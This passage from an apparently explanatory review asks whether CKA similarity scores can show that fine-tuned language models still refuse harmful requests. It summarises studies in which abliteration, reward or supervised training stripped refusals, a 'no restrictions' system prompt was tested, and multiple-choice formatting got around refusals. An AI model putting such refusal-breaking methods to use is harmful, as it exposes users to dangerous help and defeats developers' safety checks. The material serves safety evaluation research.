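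If the output vectors of the two tokens differ by a vector of length 1, the activations that feed the output step need to move only 3 units to change which token leads. Suppose those activations are typically 50 units from their mean, the participation ratio D is 10, and there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. CKA is then above 0.9999, even though the most probable reply to every harmful prompt has changed from a refusal to compliance. The score stays high because CKA depends on all the variation in the layer, and the shift that changes the leading token is a small part of it.

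The last step is to infer from the tested prompts that the model still refuses everything else it used to refuse. This inference fails if fine-tuning changed how the model responds to requests missing from the comparison inputs, such as requests in another language. The score can also miss changes on the tested prompts, because researchers usually compute it while the model reads the prompt, before it has written anything. For example, a model might start with a refusal and then help anyway. If tests have already shown that refusals are gone, someone might instead infer from the same high score that the lost behavior could easily return.

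### Evidence that the scores track behavior

If models with high similarity scores usually behave similarly, a high score could be moderately reassuring even if it doesn't guarantee similar behavior. Several studies have found correlations of this kind.

In the *ReSi* benchmark's six tests, CKA ranked first overall among 24 measures for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The *ReSi* paper recommends CKA or the related measure distance correlation for language models.

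Its detailed results are more mixed. One experiment used ten BERT models that differed only in their random seeds and classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the models' predicted probabilities was 0.48, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank. PWCCA's correlation was −0.32, so models it scored as more similar tended to make less similar predictions. For differences in accuracy, CKA's correlation was −0.06.

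Another test, closer to a safety question, checked whether each measure could separate models that had learned to rely on a shortcut from models that had not. The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data that revealed the correct label to varying degrees. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for an image network and a graph network but only 0.38 for BERT.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, report a stronger correlation. They gave 17 chat models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 20 different system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before the user's message. At every layer, they used CKA to compare activations with and without each prompt. For each model, they calculated the average share of layers where CKA fell below 0.95. This share correlated at 0.76 with how much the wording of the model's answers varied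 across system prompts.

They also tested whether the layers with low scores mattered. While a model answered coding requests under a system prompt, they replaced the activations at the five layers with the lowest CKA with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the amount of code in the answers more than doing the same at the five layers with the highest CKA. In the three largest models, the change was over 0.42 on their scale for the low-CKA layers and under 0.03 for the high-CKA layers. This is good evidence that a low score can point to layers that affect behavior.

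The correlation may partly reflect differences between model families, because six of the 17 models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and all six are among the seven with the smallest share of affected layers. The behavior in the correlation is also variety of wording, which has little to do with safety.

Usama and Chang found that safety instructions lowered CKA below 0.95 in only 7 percent of layers, compared with 5 percent for nearly empty instructions and 50 percent for personas such as a Shakespearean actor. An instruction telling the model that it had no restrictions affected the layers in almost the same pattern as instructions to be safe, with a correlation of 0.997. Yet a linear classifier could identify the category of system prompt from the activations at any layer, with an average accuracy of 98 percent.

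Usama and Chang conclude that safety prompts have only a shallow effect, which would explain why users can so often get around them. It's also possible that CKA is a poor measure of changes in safety behavior, since instructions with opposite meanings produced such similar results. The study didn't measure how much either kind of instruction changed refusals, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

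### Similarity between different models

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 open models play eight games in all 276 pairs, including each model with itself. Four games rewarded cooperation, including one in which a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. The other four were creative tasks, such as writing a haiku after brainstorming together. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better and produced less varied ideas. The predicted number of correctly guessed words was 66 percent higher for the most similar pairs than for the least similar.

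The effect remained when Potter and colleagues controlled for differences in ability and, in a separate analysis, for model size and whether the two models shared a tokenizer, belonged to the same family or were identical. They found the same trends with a debiased version of CKA. This is probably the best evidence that CKA measures something relevant to how language models behave.

The association between representation similarity and cooperation is hard to apply to fine-tuning. It was strongest in the first third of the layers, which Potter and colleagues take to mean that a shared basic understanding of words helps models cooperate. Fine-tuning usually changes those layers least, so the original and fine-tuned models would score high there whether or not the fine-tuned one still refused harmful requests.

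In an earlier study, *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that CKA can be higher when models disagree. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For each pair of models, they computed CKA separately on problems where the two gave the same answer and problems where they gave different ones. CKA averaged 0.906 when the answers matched and 0.951 when they differed. The average was highest, at 0.959, on problems both models got wrong.

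Some of this may be an artifact, because ordinary CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs, and the paper doesn't report how many problems went into each average. In science, CKA was higher on problems that most models got wrong, but in mathematics it was higher on problems that most got right (0.89, compared with 0.76 on the hard ones). Because its relation to success changes direction between subjects, CKA can't serve as a general indicator of shared reasoning.

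In the same study, untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained models had 0.612. A fairly high score can therefore come from the networks' shared design and inputs, without any shared learning. Usama and Chang also divided each model at the first layer where a classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Averaging over all the layers would hide this drop, and checking only the early layers would miss it.

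### From a wide range of scores to the top of the scale

Similarity scores in a fine-tuning check often lie between 0.98 and 1, but the correlations come from much wider ranges. Potter and colleagues' scores ran from 0.106 to 0.92. A model paired with itself scored only 0.92 because their main method averages over mismatched layers as well as matching ones. In the system-prompt study, Usama and Chang counted only whether a layer scored below 0.95, so layers scoring 0.96 and 0.9999 contributed equally to the correlation of 0.76.

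Even if the same trend continued up to 1, it would be almost undetectable in such a narrow band. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0.3 and 1 and have a linear correlation of 0.76 with some behavior. Among the models scoring between 0.98 and 1, the spread of scores is one thirty-fifth as large, while the scatter of behavior around the trend is the same. The standard formula for a restricted range then gives a correlation of 0.03. The score explains 58 percent of the variation in behavior across the full range, but only 0.1 percent among these models.

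In practice the trend may not continue, since two fine-tuned copies can differ by 0.01 for reasons unrelated to the behavior under study. Usama and Chang also prove that, for small changes in the activations, the drop in CKA grows at most with the square of the change, so a change one-tenth as large can lower the score by only about a hundredth as much. They regard this as robustness, which is reasonable if one wants to ignore noise but is a drawback when looking for a small change that matters.

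Noise also limits what such scores can show. Usama and Chang compared halves of their data under identical prompts and got a baseline CKA averaging 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. (Their threshold of 0.95 is therefore about 16 standard deviations below the baseline, not 300 as they state.) In their setup, a score of 0.995 would look the same as no change. Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem with their ratio of CKA losses on harmful and harmless prompts. In the early layers of their smaller model, the ratio reached 2.2, nearly as high as the peak in later layers that they treated as meaningful. They dismissed the early values as noise because both losses were under 0.035.

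### How much a score should change an estimate

How much a high score should reassure a developer depends on how often models score high when their refusals are intact and how often they do when their refusals are broken. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A company has 1,000 fine-tuned models, and refusals are broken in 200 of them. Before its score is known, a randomly chosen model has a 20 percent chance of being broken. The table shows how this estimate changes when the model's CKA is above or below 0.98, under three assumptions about the rates.

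| Assumption | Broken models above 0.98 | Intact models above 0.98 | Chance of being broken after a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are unrelated to refusals | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Low scores are commoner among broken models | 60% | 90% | 14% | 50% |
| High scores are commoner among broken models | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |

If broken models score above 0.98 as often as intact ones, say 90 percent of the time, a high score should not change the estimated probability that a model is intact.

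If low scores are more common among broken models, 80 of the 200 broken models and 80 of the 800 intact ones might score below 0.98. A low score then raises the chance that a model is broken from 20 to 50 percent, which is a good reason to test it again. Of the 840 models that score 0.98 or above, 120 are still broken, or 14 percent. The score can therefore help in choosing which models to retest, but it is little help in showing that the rest are intact.

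A high score could even be a bad sign. Kabir and Tiganj's reward-trained models complied with nearly every harmful request, yet stayed closer to their originals than the other altered versions did. Zhu and colleagues' smaller reasoning model still refused most harmful requests, although its last-layer CKA had fallen to 0.46. If a company's fine-tuned models were mostly of these two kinds, the models that comply with harmful requests would tend to have the higher scores.

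For a high score to lower the chance of broken refusals from 20 to 1 percent, and so clear a model, high scores would have to be about 25 times as common among intact models as among broken ones. Even if every intact model scored above 0.98, no more than 4 percent of broken models could score that high. Showing that the rate is this low would take a fairly large experiment. If a developer deliberately broke the refusals of 75 models and none scored above 0.98, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of broken models that do would still be about 4 percent.

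Each experiment on models with altered refusals covers only a handful of models, far too few to estimate these rates. The rates would also depend on the fine-tuning method, so an estimate from supervised training might not hold for reward training.

### What would make the score informative

A developer who wants to use CKA in a safety check should first try it on a positive control, a model known to have lost its refusals. The developer can make one from a copy of the same original model. It would be better to make several, using abliteration, reward training and supervised training, because these methods affect CKA differently. If any of these controls scores as high as the model under test, a high score can't rule out that kind of change.

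The check also needs a stricter baseline than Ding and colleagues' separately pretrained models. Several harmless fine-tuning runs with the same settings but different seeds would show how far CKA falls when refusal behavior persists.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, a proposal for how to document changes in a model's behavior, illustrates such controls. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice and made a placebo version by training on correct advice with the same settings. The original model recommended urgent care for 29 percent of 93 prompts describing urgent medical situations. The model trained on bad advice did so for 11 percent, while the placebo showed no significant change. The researchers therefore knew that a specific behavior had changed, and that fine-tuning in itself had not caused it, before they used CKA to try to locate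 the change.

Researchers tested whether the layer with the lowest CKA mattered by replacing its activations in the badly trained model with the original model's. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations from 11 to 23 percent, while doing the same at an early layer produced no significant recovery. They treat the CKA result as correlational and only the replacement experiment as causal. They recommend similarity measures for narrowing a search, but note that these measures can miss small but critical changes.

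CKA was less helpful for finding the location in three larger models. In all three, it was lowest at the last layer, where replacing the activations trivially reproduces the original model's output. A few dimensions with very large values dominated the scores. When the researchers rescaled all the dimensions to the same variance before computing CKA, the minimum moved to a middle layer in two models but stayed at the last layer in the third. In one of the two models where it moved, replacing activations at the new minimum produced some garbled answers, so they used a nearby layer instead.

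A test that used only the models' written answers shows why the placebo matters. The researchers added "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent prompt. The original Llama model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, but the rate barely changed for the version trained on bad medical advice. It also didn't change significantly for the placebo, which was trained on unrelated creative writing, so the lost sensitivity may have been a side effect of fine-tuning in general rather than of the medical training.

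The comparison inputs matter as much as the controls. They should include harmful and harmless requests in similar numbers, so that centering doesn't hide a shift shared by all the harmful ones. Computing the score on the mixture and on each group separately would help distinguish a shift between the groups from a change within one of them. With hundreds of prompts and thousands of dimensions, the debiased estimator is safer.

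The token position should be close to the decision whether to refuse. Zhu and colleagues use the last token of the input because the model's next prediction determines whether the reply begins as a refusal. They report the same qualitative results at another position, so the choice may not always be critical.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each harmful prompt's activation along a direction that separates refusal from compliance. Among the roughly one-third of prompts whose harmfulness rating changed, they report that larger movements away from refusal correlated with larger losses of safety, at 0.48 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger one. These correlations are modest, but they relate an internal change to behavior prompt by prompt, which a single CKA score can't do. Researchers can also look for changes that CKA gives little weight by averaging activation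 differences or by comparing SAE features, as Chopra did.

Finally, the developer should give the fine-tuned model harmful requests and see how it responds. This tests the behavior directly, without assuming which activations matter. A basic test takes few resources, so it makes sense to run it on every model and use low similarity scores to decide which ones to examine more closely.

### Limits of behavioral tests

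Behavioral tests can also mislead. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data, including math problems, science questions and general instructions. They gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and had two other models judge the answers. Llama Guard assessed whether each answer was harmful, and the other judge assessed whether it complied with the request.

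Some of the models trained on multiple-choice questions answered even harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. For the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B trained on such questions, the share of answers rated harmful rose from 27 percent before training to 49 percent after. The true change in safety is unclear because Llama Guard's ratings counted a lost ability to answer properly as harmful behavior. A keyword search for refusals would have a similar problem, since a single letter contains no refusal wording such as an apology.

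The choice of prompts could also reverse the conclusion. After training on math problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers less often than before on one set of prompts and more often on another. The judges sometimes disagreed about the trend too. As training on general instructions continued, the smallest Llama model's answers became less harmful according to one judge but more compliant according to the other. Both ratings could be right, since a model can answer a harmful request with safe, general information.

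Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking that fine-tuning achieved its purpose and measuring whether answers to safety prompts are coherent before interpreting the ratings. They also suggest putting safety prompts into the format of the fine-tuning task. For example, a model trained on multiple-choice questions would get harmful requests as multiple-choice questions, a format that other researchers have found can get around refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only small open models, English prompts and LoRA training, so the size of these problems may differ in other settings.

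The instability of behavioral tests is a fair reason to develop safety measures based on a model's internal representations, but it doesn't show that CKA is a good one. If the behavioral labels are unreliable, it is also harder to tell whether an internal measure works, because the labels determine which models count as broken.

Two models can also pass the same behavioral test and still differ in ways that matter later. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares two copies of a model that received the same safety training, one of which had first been trained on harmful examples. Both copies resist attacks about equally well on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers ask whether dangerous concepts remain more accessible inside the copy that was trained on harmful examples, and they propose checking for this before any further training. The answer matters to a developer who plans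 to keep training a model, even one that now refuses every harmful request.
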